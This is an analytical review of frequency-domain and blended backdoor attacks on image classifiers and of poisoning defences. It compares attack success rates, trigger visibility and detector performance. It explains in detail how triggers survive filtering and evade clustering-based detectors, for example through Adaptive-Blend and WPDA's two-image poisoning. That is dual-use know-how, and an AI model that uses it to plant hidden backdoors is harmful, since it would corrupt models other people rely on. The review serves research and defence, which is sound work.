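A third measure, LPIPS, compares features that a trained network extracts from the two images, where 0 means no difference. LFBA scored between 0.0001 and 0.0003. These figures come from a 2024 preprint. *Low-Frequency Black-Box Backdoor Attack via Evolutionary Algorithm* appeared at a conference in February 2025 with more experiments on vision transformers.

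LFBA's advantage in clean accuracy over FTrojan on GTSRB, 98.42% against 96.63%, may not be real. The LFBA paper's FTrojan figures for MNIST and GTSRB match those in Wang and colleagues' FTrojan paper to the second decimal. Wang and colleagues used a smaller GTSRB network than LFBA's, and it reached only 97.20% without poisoning. If the LFBA paper copied their figures, the gap reflects the different networks at least as much as the different attacks.

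### Compression and filtering

The more informative experiment applied filters and JPEG compression to CIFAR-10 test images before the model classified them. It included a version of LFBA that searched the whole spectrum instead of only the low frequencies but was otherwise unchanged.

| Treatment of test images | LFBA: ASR | LFBA, whole spectrum: ASR | FTrojan: ASR | BadNets: ASR | LFBA: clean accuracy |
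|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99.88% | 99.73% | 99.82% | 98.78% | 92.91% |
| Gaussian blur, 3×3 pixels | 98.52% | 7.81% | 6.47% | 15.11% | 72.23% |
| Gaussian blur, 5×5 pixels | 97.27% | 3.59% | 3.25% | 6.88% | 53.54% |
| Wiener filter, 5×5 pixels | 95.65% | 3.66% | 5.28% | 90.81% | 52.03% |
| JPEG, quality 90 | 89.75% | 9.54% | 9.36% | 97.85% | 82.72% |
| JPEG, quality 50 | 75.93% | 8.54% | 8.58% | 92.59% | 76.19% |

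Without a filter, both versions of LFBA worked on nearly every image. Even a light blur reduced the ASR of the whole-spectrum version to below 8%, but barely changed that of the low-frequency version. Both versions used the same search method, so the low frequencies must account for most of the difference.

LFBA was less robust to JPEG compression, with an ASR of 75.93% at quality 50, compared with 92.59% for the plain BadNets patch. JPEG rounds low frequencies as well as high ones. At quality 50, the standard brightness table rounds the average of each 8×8 block in steps of two levels, and LFBA's typical change is only 1.6 levels, so rounding can easily erase it. The patch is much stronger, so it survives compression despite its hard edges.

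JPEG compression at quality 90 reduced the LFBA model's clean accuracy by about ten points, while the models with the other three triggers lost two to four. Perhaps rounding errors in the low-frequency coefficients sometimes resemble the trigger and push ordinary images towards the target class. Counting how many misclassified images were assigned to that class would test this.

### Removing detail as a trigger

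Liu, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Stealthy Low-frequency Backdoor Attack against Deep Neural Networks*, remove high frequencies from the image instead of adding a pattern. They use the Fourier transform, a close relative of the DCT, and arrange the coefficients with the lowest frequencies at the centre. They then set every coefficient beyond a chosen distance from the centre, called the cut-off radius, to zero and transform back. A large radius removes only the finest detail, but the picture becomes visibly blurred as the radius shrinks.

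They assume a more powerful attacker than LFBA does, one who trains the model and returns it to a customer. The attacker still poisons the data in the ordinary way, by filtering some training images and relabeling them as the target class. The table below shows the results with 1% of the training images poisoned. The last column gives the largest cut-off radius that still worked well, as a share of the maximum for that image size.

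| Dataset | Model | Clean accuracy | ASR | Largest effective radius |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | AlexNet | 99.37% | 99.78% | 86% |
| CIFAR-10 | ResNet-18 | 87.74% | 97.10% | 75% |
| GTSRB | ResNet-18 | 98.47% | 98.27% | 81% |
| CelebA | ResNet-18 | 77.92% | 99.62% | 78% |

Liu and colleagues say that the attack doesn't reduce clean accuracy, but they give no figure for an unpoisoned model. On CIFAR-10, the triggered images had a PSNR of 32.9 dB, which corresponds to a typical pixel change of about 6 levels out of 255. That is nearly four times LFBA's change, but most of it falls on edges and texture, where it is harder to see than on a plain background.

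In the first version of the attack, a model trained to respond to one cut-off radius also responded to similar ones, so the backdoor could activate by accident. Liu and colleagues therefore introduced a "precision mode", which filters additional training images at nearby radii but leaves their labels correct. This teaches the model to associate only the exact radius with the target class. It made the backdoor much more selective but slightly lowered its ASR.

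Precision mode addresses one kind of accidental activation. Photographs also lose fine detail when a camera is out of focus or when software shrinks and enlarges them, but this weakens the high frequencies gradually instead of cutting them off at a radius. In their experiment on precision mode, Liu and colleagues didn't test whether such images activate the backdoor. If they do, the model's owner might notice that it keeps giving the same wrong answer for blurry pictures.

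The low-pass attack also fails in a way that LFBA does not. Write $A(x, r)$ for an image filtered at radius $r$, and $r_t$ for the attacker's radius. If a defender filters every image again at a smaller radius $r'$, then

$$A(A(x, r_t),\, r') = A(x, r')$$

The clean photograph and its triggered copy become identical, apart from rounding, so no model can treat them differently. The same filter would leave a trigger made of low-frequency waves intact. The low-pass attack also leaves a spectrum that is almost empty above the cut-off, which is unusual for a photograph and the opposite of the traces Zeng and colleagues found. Liu and colleagues tested three defences but not a frequency detector.

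### FTrojan and the middle and high bands

FTrojan, by Wang and colleagues, instead changes higher frequencies. It separates the image's brightness from its colour, because people are less sensitive to small changes in colour. It then divides the colour channels into blocks, takes the DCT of each block, and adds a fixed amount to one coefficient in the middle of the frequency range and one at the top. The high-frequency change is harder to see, but a low-pass filter can erase it. The mid-frequency change is meant to be more robust.

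Wang and colleagues report that, at 5% poisoning, the default version of the attack has an average ASR of 98.78% and lowers clean accuracy by an average of 0.56 points. In their results table, however, the default version averages higher on both measures across the five datasets, with an ASR of 99.67% and a loss of 0.71 points. The reported figures match the averages over all 23 combinations of dataset and variant, including weaker variants that put the trigger directly in the red, green and blue channels.

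On CIFAR-10, the variants with only the middle or only the high coefficient both had an ASR of 99.90% against a small network whose unpoisoned accuracy was 87.12%. The choice between these bands made almost no difference when the images were not filtered.

Wang and colleagues chose the strength of FTrojan's trigger partly to withstand Gaussian blurring. In the LFBA experiment, however, a light Gaussian blur lowered FTrojan's attack success rate on CIFAR-10 to 6.47%. The two teams used different networks, but a drop that large suggests that FTrojan depends on the model receiving unfiltered images.

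### WPDA and two poisoned images

A poisoning ratio of 5% means 2,500 images on CIFAR-10. Song, Li and colleagues (2026), in *WPDA*, report an ASR of 98.12% with two.

WPDA uses wavelet packets, which split an image into frequency bands as the DCT does but also record where in the image each frequency occurs. The attacker splits the images into bands, subdivides each band, and measures the average content of every subdivision across the dataset. Within each larger band, the attacker puts the trigger into the subdivision with the highest average, assuming that the network relies on it most. Unlike LFBA, WPDA leaves out the lowest band, because changes to it are too visible.

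The trigger starts as the Hello Kitty picture, but the attacker replaces its content in each frequency band with that band's average. This produces a texture that repeats every few pixels, with no trace of the cartoon. In the poisoned training images, the texture replaces the photograph's content in the chosen bands, which leaves the network less to learn from besides the trigger. At test time, the attacker adds the texture without deleting anything, so that the picture looks more natural.

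In a 2024 preprint, Song and colleagues compare WPDA with other attacks on CIFAR-10, using PreAct-ResNet18. WABA is a wavelet attack that mixes a picture into the lowest-frequency band.

| Attack | ASR with 2 poisoned images (0.004%) | ASR with 50 poisoned images (0.1%) |
|---|---|---|
| WPDA | 98.12% | 99.76% |
| WABA | 5.87% | 86.16% |
| Blended | 4.81% | 56.11% |
| SIG | 0.53% | 54.88% |
| LF (smooth trigger) | 0.94% | 12.72% |

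Clean accuracy was between 93% and 95% in every case. The result with two images depends on the network and the dataset. On VGG19-BN, WPDA's ASR was 77.50% on CIFAR-10 and 64.96% with four poisoned images on Tiny ImageNet. Both figures are still far above those of the competing attacks.

Part of WPDA's advantage comes from the strength of its trigger. At the lowest poisoning ratios, Song and colleagues made the trigger stronger at test time than in training, because a model that has seen only two examples of it responds poorly to a weak version. Chen and colleagues had used the same method in 2017. A fair comparison would give Blended a stronger test trigger too, and it would help to know how an unpoisoned model responds to WPDA's.

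Two poisoned images are also very hard to find. With VGG19-BN on CIFAR-10, two detectors that look for unusual groups in a network's internal activity found no poisoned images at any poisoning ratio up to 0.1%. STRIP found 42% of the poisoned images at 0.1%, but none when there were only two. It flagged about one clean image in ten.

### Mixing two images in the frequency domain

Like Blended, WABA and related attacks combine two pictures, but they do it band by band instead of pixel by pixel. FIBA, for example, mixes the low-frequency amplitudes of a second picture into the photograph. In the LFBA comparison at 5% poisoning, FIBA's ASR was 68.83% on CIFAR-10 and above 92% on the other four datasets.

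DFDT, from 2025, takes the DCT of a photograph's colour channels and of a trigger picture, then applies a wavelet transform to the high-frequency part of each. It mixes the two only in the band that holds diagonal detail, where people notice changes least. Some additional training images carry the trigger but keep their correct labels. DFDT uses them to make the network's internal representations of poisoned and clean images more similar, so that a detector can't separate them. Liu and colleagues instead used correctly labelled images to make a backdoor selective.

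DFDT's reported ASR is close to 100%, with clean accuracy near 94%. The reported clean accuracy of over 98.45% on every dataset once poisoning passed 3% can't be right for CIFAR-100, where an unpoisoned PreAct-ResNet18 reaches about 71%. The most likely explanation is that ASR and clean accuracy were swapped in the text, but the error is a reason to treat DFDT's figures with caution until someone reproduces them.

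### Tests against older defences

FTrojan, LFBA, the low-pass attack and DFDT all pass Neural Cleanse, which flags a model when its anomaly index exceeds 2. The low-pass models scored between 0.67 and 1.51 on CIFAR-10. FTrojan scored 1.85, closer to the limit, and an unpoisoned model scored 1.25. This is not surprising, since Neural Cleanse searches for a small pattern and these triggers cover the whole image.

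STRIP, which overlays other images on each input, accepted 77.40% of FTrojan's triggered images on CIFAR-10 and 98.00% on GTSRB. Wang and colleagues suggest that the overlaid images change the spectrum enough to stop the trigger from working, so that a triggered image behaves like a clean one.

Attempts to repair the models did little better. Fine-pruning removes neurons that are mostly inactive on clean images. On a low-pass model, it lowered the ASR only after clean accuracy had dropped to about 40%. NAD, which fine-tunes a model under the guidance of a second network, lowered FTrojan's ASR on CIFAR-10 only from 99.80% to 99.41%.

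The claims about frequency inspection are less well supported. The LFBA researchers averaged the spectra of 10,000 images and found that those with LFBA's trigger looked like clean ones, while FTrojan's had two clear spikes. They concluded that frequency inspection is ineffective against LFBA. A detection rate would have been better evidence, because a trained detector can pick up differences that people would not see in a plot. Zeng and colleagues' detector did so for about half of their smooth triggers on GTSRB.

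### Which band works best?

*Low-Frequency Black-Box Backdoor Attack via Evolutionary Algorithm* argues for using low frequencies because they survive compression and blurring and can hide larger changes without spoiling the picture. The filter tests support the claim about blurring very well but only partly support the claim about compression.

*Rethinking CNN's Generalization to Backdoor Attack from Frequency Domain* argues the opposite. Its experiment used a trigger of fixed random noise confined to either the low or the high frequencies. In the high band, a noise strength of 0.06 was enough for a high ASR. The low band needed noise about 13 times stronger, at 0.8, and the ASR was still lower. The proposed reason is that low frequencies carry the shapes and colours that determine an image's true label, so a trigger there has to compete with them.

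The comparison uses the same absolute scale in both bands, which favours the high-frequency band. Photographs have much larger low-frequency coefficients, which also vary more from picture to picture, so noise of a given size is less distinct there. This can make a low-frequency trigger harder for the network to learn as well as harder for a filter or detector to pick out.

This disadvantage disappears when many images are poisoned. At 5% poisoning on CIFAR-10, LFBA had an ASR of 99.88% with a typical change of 1.6 levels, while FTrojan had 99.82% with a change of about 2.2 levels. So a well-chosen low-frequency trigger can work with a smaller total change than a high-frequency one.

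Low-frequency attacks vary widely in success when fewer images are poisoned. At a 0.1% poisoning rate on CIFAR-10, LFBA's ASR was about 20% and WABA's was 86.16%, although both attacks use the low band and were tested on PreAct-ResNet18. WPDA did better than both on CIFAR-10 by avoiding the lowest band, but on Tiny ImageNet with VGG19-BN, its ASR at the same rate was 90.30%, compared with 93.40% for WABA. The strength and shape of a trigger seem to matter at least as much as its band.

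Researchers also disagree about which changes people can see. The LFBA paper treats low frequencies as a good place to hide a trigger, whereas Song and colleagues avoid the lowest band because changes there are visible, and Wang and colleagues warn that a strong low-frequency trigger can look abnormal. PSNR can't settle this because it depends only on the total squared change, regardless of band. SSIM and LPIPS are more sensitive to the kind of change, but a better test would be to ask people to pick out the altered images, with triggers in different bands adjusted to have the same ASR.

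## What raises and lowers the attack success rate

Wu and colleagues' benchmark lets researchers compare Blended with LF, the smooth trigger of Zeng and colleagues, by changing one factor at a time. *Supplementary Material of "BackdoorBench"* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2022) lists the default settings. Blended uses the Hello Kitty picture at a blend ratio of 0.2, and the LF trigger comes from a search over 100 images. The target is always the dataset's first class, which is "airplane" on CIFAR-10. The rates below are for models without a defence unless otherwise noted.

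### The number of poisoned images

Wu and colleagues trained PreAct-ResNet18 on CIFAR-10 at each of the benchmark's five poisoning ratios, from 0.1% to 10%. For most attacks, the ASR rose with the ratio. But some defences also work better at higher ratios, so raising the ratio doesn't always help the attacker.

Two 2024 studies report results for both attacks at the ends of this range, using the same dataset and network. The 10% results are from Lin and colleagues, and the others are from a preprint by Song and colleagues.

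| Poisoned images | Poisoning ratio | Blended: ASR | LF: ASR |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.004% | 4.81% | 0.94% |
| 50 | 0.1% | 56.11% | 12.72% |
| 5,000 | 10% | 99.92% | 99.28% |

At 10% the two attacks are practically equal, but at 0.1% Blended works more than four times as often. LF evidently needs more examples.

The result with two poisoned images also approximates a control that Zeng and colleagues left out, which is testing the trigger on a clean model. A model trained with two poisoned images in 50,000 is almost clean, and it gave the target class for 0.94% of images with the LF trigger. An unpoisoned model would do that for about 0.7% of images by ordinary error. This version of the trigger therefore has almost no effect until a model learns it, so nearly all of the 99.28% success rate at 10% poisoning must come from a backdoor. Zeng and colleagues' own trigger might have more effect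 on a clean model, because their search picks the target class that the pattern already favours, whereas the benchmark fixes the class in advance.

*Boosting Backdoor Attack with A Learnable Poisoning Sample Selection Strategy* (2023) reports results for Blended on ResNet-34 at poisoning ratios between about 0.2% and 1%. The attacker took the same number of images from every class except the target, so one image per class means 99 poisoned images on CIFAR-100 and 199 on Tiny ImageNet. With randomly chosen images, the ASR on CIFAR-100 rose from 37.53% at a poisoning ratio of 0.198% to 81.47% at a ratio of 0.99%. On Tiny ImageNet, it rose from 66.73% to 89.96% over almost the same range of ratios.

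At the same poisoning ratio, the ASR is higher on Tiny ImageNet than on CIFAR-100, but Tiny ImageNet has twice as many training images and therefore twice as many poisoned ones. Most of the gap disappears at equal numbers of poisoned images. With about 200, the ASR was 59.98% on CIFAR-100 and 66.73% on Tiny ImageNet. With about 400, it was 77.37% and 78.79%. The number of poisoned images may therefore be a better guide to the ASR than the ratio when datasets differ in size.

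This would also help explain why a tiny poisoning ratio is enough on ImageNet-1K. In 2022 Wu and colleagues poisoned 0.1% of it, roughly 1,300 images, and reported a high ASR for both BadNets and Blended on PreAct-ResNet18. Clean accuracy was 69.22%, against 72.33% for an unpoisoned model. They cite a public leaderboard for the baseline, so different training settings could account for the three-point gap.

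### Weak and strong triggers

The 2017 face experiments suggested that a model trained on a faint blended trigger responds well to a stronger one, but a model trained on a strong trigger does not respond well to a fainter one. Wu and colleagues tested this on CIFAR-10 with PreAct-ResNet18 and VGG19-BN. They used blend ratios of 0.01, 0.05, 0.1, 0.2 and 0.4, and paired every training ratio with every test ratio.

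At 5% poisoning, the asymmetry held only when the blend ratio in training was above 0.05. Below that, stronger test triggers didn't reliably activate the backdoor, apparently because the model hadn't learned the pattern well enough. At a ratio of 0.01, no pixel changes by more than about 2.5 levels out of 255, and 8-bit rounding can erase much of that change.

A model that learned a weak trigger responded to a wider range of trigger strengths than one trained on a strong trigger. Wu and colleagues found the same pattern in a 2022 test of three blend ratios. Training at 0.1 produced a model that also responded to triggers at 0.2 and 0.3, but after training at 0.3, weaker triggers often failed. An attacker therefore does best to train with the weakest trigger the model can still learn, which is also the hardest to see.

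The threshold for Blended varies between experiments. Chen and colleagues succeeded with a training ratio of 0.02 and far fewer poisoned images. They used aligned photographs of faces, which look much more alike than the animals and vehicles in CIFAR-10, so a faint overlay may stand out more clearly. They also trained for 450 passes, while the benchmark uses 100. Wu and colleagues found that a higher poisoning ratio made models respond to a wider range of triggers, so the threshold probably falls as the number of poisoned images grows.

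Measurements in each layer showed that triggered images activated neurons more strongly as the test ratio increased. In models trained on a strong trigger, the response to a weak one faded quickly from layer to layer, and by the end of the network it was too small to change the prediction.

### Which images to poison

Attackers usually choose the images at random. Wu and colleagues compared this with three rules that use a model trained on the clean dataset. Suppose the attacker is considering three photographs of cats:

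- The model gives one of them a 1% probability of being a cat and is nearly sure it is a dog. The *least confidence* rule picks this photograph, because it looks for a low probability of the true class.
- It gives another one 20% for cat and about 9% for each of the other nine classes. The *maximum entropy* rule picks this one, because the probabilities are spread most evenly.
- It gives the last one 49% for cat and 48% for dog. The *minimum margin* rule picks it, because the two leading classes are almost tied.

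The test compared four rules for choosing which images to poison. It covered BadNets, Blended, LF and one other attack on CIFAR-10 and GTSRB, with PreAct-ResNet18. At 1% poisoning, random choice and minimum margin generally had a higher ASR than the other two rules. At 10%, most of the rules performed about equally well. This is expected, because a rule that must select 5,000 images has to include many ordinary ones, and the ASR is already close to its maximum.

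Choosing difficult images doesn't help a dirty-label attack, where the false label already contradicts the picture, although Turner and colleagues made their clean-label attack work by making images harder to recognise. A clear photograph of a cat labelled "airplane" forces the model to rely on the trigger, while a confusing one may be easier to memorise without it. The least confidence and maximum entropy rules may also pick too many images from a few difficult classes. Wu and colleagues suggested in a January 2024 draft that minimum margin suits a backdoor better because it considers only the two leading classes. That isn't fully convincing, since a photograph on the border between cat and dog is not necessarily close to "airplane".

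They described finding a better rule than random choice for selecting which images to poison as an open problem. *Boosting Backdoor Attack with A Learnable Poisoning Sample Selection Strategy* proposes one, LPS, which uses a surrogate model to choose the images. The table compares LPS with random choice and an earlier method, FUS, for the Blended attack. The surrogate was a ResNet-18 and the victim a ResNet-34.

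| Dataset | Poisoned images | Random: ASR | FUS: ASR | LPS: ASR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | 99 | 37.53% | 38.65% | 38.64% |
| CIFAR-100 | 495 | 81.47% | 86.14% | 93.29% |
| Tiny ImageNet | 199 | 66.73% | 70.95% | 82.76% |
| Tiny ImageNet | 995 | 89.96% | 93.19% | 98.08% |

On Tiny ImageNet, 199 well-chosen images worked nearly as well as about 600 random ones, which had an attack success rate of 84.87%. With only 99 images on CIFAR-100, careful selection made no real difference. The gap was about one point, less than the standard deviation of 2.23 points between runs with random selection. With 495 images, that standard deviation was only 0.26 points, so the 12-point advantage of LPS is too large to be explained by chance.

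### Datasets and networks

In 2022, Wu and colleagues tested backdoor attacks on PreAct-ResNet18 at 5% poisoning. Blended's attack success rate varied less across the four standard datasets than any other attack's. Abad and colleagues published very different results in November 2025. The table shows their averages for Blended without a defence, along with clean accuracy for CIFAR-100.

| Dataset and measure | DenseNet-121 | ResNet-18 | VGG-19 | ViT-B/16 |
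|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, ASR | 100.0% | 100.0% | 99.99% | 99.96% |
| CIFAR-100, ASR | 49.62% | 51.24% | 37.02% | 99.46% |
| ImageNet-1K, ASR | 89.79% | 84.67% | 87.16% | 90.78% |
| CIFAR-100, clean accuracy with Blended | 69.43% | 66.41% | 54.42% | 91.19% |
| CIFAR-100, clean accuracy without poisoning | 79.09% | 76.87% | 72.44% | 91.09% |

CIFAR-100 is not too hard for the blended trigger, since the vision transformer learned the trigger almost perfectly on that dataset, and ImageNet-1K is harder still.

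Each average covers a single dataset, network and attack, so the main thing left to average over is the poisoning ratio. Abad and colleagues used ratios of 0.5%, 1%, 5% and 20%, although they don't state that the table combines all four. They also trained models without poisoned images, but the averages can't include these, because the MNIST figures would then be well below 100%.

At a poisoning ratio of 0.5%, the attacker poisons 250 images on CIFAR-100 but about 6,400 on ImageNet-1K. If the averages cover all four ratios, weak results at the lowest ones could therefore lower the CIFAR-100 average while leaving the ImageNet-1K average high. With BadExpert, a defence that hardly reduced the ASR on CIFAR-100, the ASR averaged over attacks and networks rose from 66.8% at 0.5% poisoning to 98.7% at 20%, which fits this explanation.

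Low poisoning ratios are probably not the whole explanation, however. In the 2023 selection study, Blended reached an ASR of 59.98% on CIFAR-100 at about 0.4% poisoning and 81.47% at about 1%. If ASR doesn't fall as the poisoning ratio rises, the average over Abad and colleagues' four ratios should be at least 76%. Abad and colleagues don't report their blend ratio or trigger image, and a fainter or more complicated trigger could account for some of the shortfall.

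Some of the training runs may also have failed. On VGG-19, Blended lowered the average clean accuracy by 18 points, far more than in other studies. If three runs had reached the normal 72.44% and the fourth had fallen to 1%, the level of guessing, the average would be 54.6%, close to the reported 54.42%. Similarly, DenseNet-121 averaged 76.78% on MNIST under the image-bending attack WaNet, instead of about 99%. Three normal runs and one that gives every digit the same label would average about 77%. The other two convolutional networks lost about ten points under Blended, which a single complete failure explains less well. Results from the individual runs would show whether any failed. Without them, 50% is not a reliable estimate of how well Blended works on CIFAR-100.

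Blended's attack success rate (ASR) varied little when Wu and colleagues compared three convolutional networks, PreAct-ResNet18, VGG19-BN and ConvNeXt-tiny. The January 2024 draft gives the poisoning ratio as 1%. Attacks that create a different trigger for every image generally did worse on VGG19-BN. To find out why, Wu and colleagues gave each network a set of images, half of which had the trigger. For each neuron, they calculated the share of triggered images among those that activated it most strongly. They scored each layer by the highest share among its neurons, which shows how closely at least one neuron follows the trigger. These scores closely matched the ASRs. Wu and colleagues suggest that residual connections, which carry a layer's input past the layer unchanged, amplify the backdoor signal. VGG19-BN lacks these connections, but the networks also differ in other ways, so this explanation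 remains a hypothesis.

Vision transformers are at least as vulnerable to Blended as convolutional networks in these tests. In 2022, Wu and colleagues fine-tuned a ViT-B/16, pretrained on ImageNet, on CIFAR-10 with 10% poisoning. The ASR was very high for every attack they tried. They added the triggers to the original 32-pixel images before enlarging the images to 224 pixels, which made the triggers smoother. The transformer in Abad and colleagues' CIFAR-100 experiment was almost certainly pretrained too, since its clean accuracy was above 91%. Its higher ASR may come from pretraining rather than architecture. Abad and colleagues didn't test LF.

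### Why models learn the trigger early

Models usually learn poisoned images long before ordinary ones. In 2022, Wu and colleagues tested Blended and LF on CIFAR-10 at 10% poisoning. For both attacks, the loss on triggered test images dropped within the first few passes through the data, while the loss on clean test images fell more slowly and stayed much higher.

The explanation lies in the gradients, which determine how each image changes the model's weights. Clean images belong to ten classes and often push a weight in opposite directions. Poisoned images all share a pattern and a label, so they tend to push it the same way. Wu and colleagues measured this agreement with the gradient signal-to-noise ratio:

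$$\text{GSNR} = \frac{(\text{mean gradient})^2}{\text{variance of the gradients}}$$

If three poisoned images have gradients of 0.9, 1.0 and 1.1 for a weight, the ratio is 150. If three clean images have gradients of −2, 1 and 2, it is about 0.04. The clean images' gradients are larger on the whole, but they mostly cancel out.

In the early passes, poisoned images had a much higher ratio and a larger average gradient than clean ones. As a result, the overall direction of training was closer to that of the poisoned images, even though they made up only a tenth of the data.

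A low poisoning ratio weakens this effect. The benchmark trains in batches of 128 images, so at 10% poisoning a typical batch contains about 13 poisoned images, but at 0.1% only about one batch in eight contains any. Between those batches, the model can lose what it learned from the poisoned images. Wu and colleagues counted how often a model classified a training image according to its label in one pass through the data but not in the next. This happened more often to poisoned images than to clean ones at 0.1% and 0.5% poisoning, and less often at 5% and 10%.

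When Wu and colleagues varied the blend ratio at 10% poisoning, models learned the backdoor faster with stronger blending. Models learned the other backdoors early, but with BadNets the training loss sometimes fell more slowly on poisoned images than on clean ones, although the backdoor eventually worked. Wu and colleagues suggest that random cropping and similar changes to the images disturb BadNets' small patch.

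The models also seem to learn different features from the two triggers. Wu and colleagues mapped which frequencies most influenced each model's answer, using one triggered image per attack. Most backdoored models relied on high frequencies, while the model attacked with LF relied more on low ones. A single image is weak evidence, but the result is consistent with the smooth trigger's design.

### How visible the two triggers are

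Wu and colleagues compared poisoned images with clean ones using seven measures of image quality. Most attacks, including Blended, made only a small difference, but LF stood out on Fréchet inception distance (FID).

The measures don't treat the two triggers equally. SSIM compares small regions of the clean image $x$ and the triggered image $y$:

$$\text{SSIM} = \frac{(2\mu_x\mu_y + C_1)(2\sigma_{xy} + C_2)}{(\mu_x^2 + \mu_y^2 + C_1)(\sigma_x^2 + \sigma_y^2 + C_2)}$$

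Here $\mu$ is the average brightness of a region, $\sigma^2$ is its variance and $\sigma_{xy}$ is the covariance between the two versions. The constants are usually 6.5 and 58.5 for pixel values up to 255.

SSIM falls much less for a smooth trigger than for a blended cartoon, at least on plain backgrounds. If a smooth trigger brightens a whole region from an average of 120 to 140, the variance stays the same, so SSIM only falls to about 0.99. If a cartoon outline is blended into the clear sky from the earlier example, which has a value of 200 everywhere, and leaves half of the region at 160 and half at 210, the typical change is about 29 levels instead of 20. But SSIM drops to about 0.09, because the outline adds an edge to the region.

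The FID values don't measure the trigger alone, because Wu and colleagues compared poisoned images with clean images of the target class. On CIFAR-10, this meant comparing triggered cats and trucks with ordinary airplanes, so even an invisible trigger would have a fairly high FID. This affects both Blended and LF, so LF's higher value still suggests a more noticeable change.

SSIM compares an image with its clean original, which a person checking a training set doesn't have, so it is a poor model of inspection. Five of the seven measures don't require the original: BRISQUE, which estimates quality from the image's statistics, and four CLIP scores for quality, noisiness, naturalness and realism. Most poisoned images again scored close to clean ones on these five measures.

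## Defences during data screening and training

A defender who holds the training data can look for poisoned images and remove them, or train in a way that keeps the model from learning the backdoor. Most methods of both kinds begin by training a network on the suspect data, because the network's response to a poisoned image can reveal more than the image itself. The frequency detector of Zeng and colleagues is an exception because it examines only the image's spectrum.

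### Two groups in one class

Suppose an attacker adds a trigger to images of dogs, frogs and trucks and relabels them "airplane". A network trained on this data classifies real airplanes by their wings and the sky, and the poisoned images by the trigger. Its internal activations may therefore differ between the two groups, even though the predicted class is the same.

The defender can look for this difference with activation clustering. The defender runs every training image through the trained network and records the activations of the last hidden layer, a list of numbers (512 in ResNet-18) from which the network computes its answer. For each label, the defender then compresses these lists and uses k-means to sort the images into two groups. K-means repeatedly assigns each image to the nearer of two centres and moves each centre to the average of its images. It also splits a clean class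 in two, so the defender needs another sign of poisoning, such as one group being much smaller than the other.

Spectral signatures use the same activations but give each image a score:

$$s_i = \big((h_i - \bar{h}) \cdot v\big)^2$$

Here $h_i$ is the list of activations for image $i$, $\bar{h}$ is the average for its class, and $v$ is the direction in which the class varies most. The defender removes the images with the highest scores, usually 1.5 times the number the attacker might have poisoned, and retrains the model on the rest.

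Simple geometry shows when this can work. Let $\varepsilon$ be the poisoned share of the target class and $\Delta$ the distance between the average activations of its poisoned and clean images. The gap between the groups adds $\varepsilon(1-\varepsilon)\Delta^2$ to the variance along the line that joins them. The centre of the poisoned group lies $(1-\varepsilon)\Delta$ from the class average, and that of the clean group $\varepsilon\Delta$. On CIFAR-10, if all the poisoned images come from other classes, this gives:

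| Poisoning ratio | Poisoned images | Share of target class | Added variance | Distance from average: poisoned | Distance from average: clean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 50 | 1% | 0.01 Δ² | 0.99 Δ | 0.01 Δ |
| 1% | 500 | 9% | 0.08 Δ² | 0.91 Δ | 0.09 Δ |
| 5% | 2,500 | 33% | 0.22 Δ² | 0.67 Δ | 0.33 Δ |
| 10% | 5,000 | 50% | 0.25 Δ² | 0.50 Δ | 0.50 Δ |

With 50 poisoned images, the trigger hardly affects the variance. Unless the clean and poisoned images are about ten standard deviations apart, the direction $v$ will reflect some ordinary difference, such as whether an airplane is in flight or on a runway. With 5,000 poisoned images, the direction is easy to find, but both groups have similar scores, so the defender can't tell which to remove. Activation clustering has the same problem at this ratio because neither group is smaller. The difficulty of detecting very few poisoned images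 may explain why two detectors of this type missed WPDA's poisoned images.

A few trusted images can help when the poisoning rate is high. SCAn, a later clustering method, fits two bell-shaped distributions to each class and by default also uses ten clean images per class. Aseervatham and colleagues tested it on CIFAR-10 at 10% poisoning, where the target class contains about as many poisoned images as clean ones. Its average F1 score was 96.19% at a blend ratio of 0.2. F1 is high only if most flagged images are poisoned (precision) and most poisoned images are flagged (recall).

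LF, the smooth trigger, was not tested. When there are few poisoned images, LF ones probably separate less clearly from clean images than Blended ones do, because the network has to learn a trigger before its activations can reveal it, and it needs more examples to learn LF.

### Making triggered images harder to separate

Qi and colleagues challenged the assumption behind these methods in *Circumventing Backdoor Defenses That Are Based on Latent Separability*. Their attack, Adaptive-Blend, brings poisoned and clean images closer together in the network's latent space. Each poisoned image carries only part of the trigger, so the poisoned images have less in common. Some other triggered images keep their correct labels, so the network has to weigh the trigger against the rest of the picture. At test time the attacker uses the whole trigger.

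In the geometry above, this lowers $\Delta$ without changing the number of poisoned images. Qi and colleagues found that detectors based on separation, including activation clustering and spectral signatures, could miss the poisoned images. Adaptive-Blend can still be very effective. *Anti-Backdoor Coreset Selection via Cumulative Entropy* (Zhao and Wressnegger, 2026) reports that when 5% of the training images were poisoned and ResNet18 was trained without a defence, the attack's ASR was at least 95% on CIFAR-10 and above 99% on GTSRB.

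### Finding pixels that vary too little

In June 2025, Aseervatham and colleagues proposed a defence based on pixel variance. The value of a pixel at any one position varies a lot between photographs. A blended trigger reduces that variation because it replaces part of each photograph with the same pattern. A blend ratio of $\alpha$ multiplies the variance by $(1-\alpha)^2$, which leaves 64% of it at a ratio of 0.2 and none for an opaque patch.

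The method works as follows:

1. The defender trains very small networks, with one or two convolutional layers, on the suspect data. They can memorise a simple trigger but are poor at recognising ordinary objects.
2. In each class, the 20 images that a small network classifies correctly with the most confidence become the suspects. A statistical test compares them with the least confident images, to see whether the most influential pixel matters unusually much to the suspects.
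3. If it does, the defender picks out pixels that both influence the network strongly and vary little among the suspects. Their average values form a candidate trigger.
4. The defender pastes the candidate onto images from other classes and keeps it if the network often changes its answer to the suspect class.
5. A second small network learns to recognise the candidate and searches the training set for it.

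This method needs no clean dataset and gives the defender a picture of the suspected trigger, which a person can inspect. The table compares the method's average F1 scores with those of three others at 10% poisoning. AGPD, like SCAn, uses ten clean images per class. ABL is a training method, described below, but is tested here as a detector.

| Dataset | Blend ratio | Variance-based | SCAn | AGPD | ABL |
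|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.1 | 93.34% | 92.80% | 90.38% | 68.60% |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.2 | 96.85% | 96.19% | 90.22% | 76.58% |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.5 | 98.68% | 99.14% | 90.68% | 84.40% |
| Tiny ImageNet | 0.1 | 83.12% | 75.80% | 65.02% | 78.03% |
| Tiny ImageNet | 0.2 | 93.62% | 84.58% | 72.76% | 87.03% |
| Tiny ImageNet | 0.5 | 98.05% | 92.31% | 79.50% | 92.01% |

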